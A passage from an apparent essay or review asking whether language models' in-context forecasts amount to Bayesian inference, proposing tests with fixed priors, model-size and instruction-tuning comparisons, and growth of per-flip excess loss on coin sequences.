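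But one could use this defence to explain away almost any result. Any language model assigns probabilities to whole sequences, and with enough freedom in choosing hypotheses, one can describe those probabilities as a Bayesian average. The account is testable only if researchers fix the hypotheses and the prior before the test. They could estimate both from a language model's behavior on short prompts, then predict its forecasts on prompts that are longer, reordered or changed partway through. Feder and Urbanke's small transformers passed a test of this kind, with a prior that Feder and Urbanke had chosen themselves.

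If the failures are only approximation errors, they should also shrink as models improve. The larger Qwen model had about half the extra loss of the smaller one, but GPT-4 failed coin tests that most of the weaker models passed. Falck and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning caused GPT-4's failures, so a fair comparison would test models of different sizes before and after tuning.

Longer prompts would provide another check. Over 1,000 flips, having to learn an unknown bias adds about 5 bits to the Bayes predictor's total loss. If the extra loss stayed at 0.020 bits per flip, it would add 20 bits over the same flips, and the total would keep growing in proportion to their number. For an approximation that improves with evidence, the extra loss per flip would instead fall towards zero.
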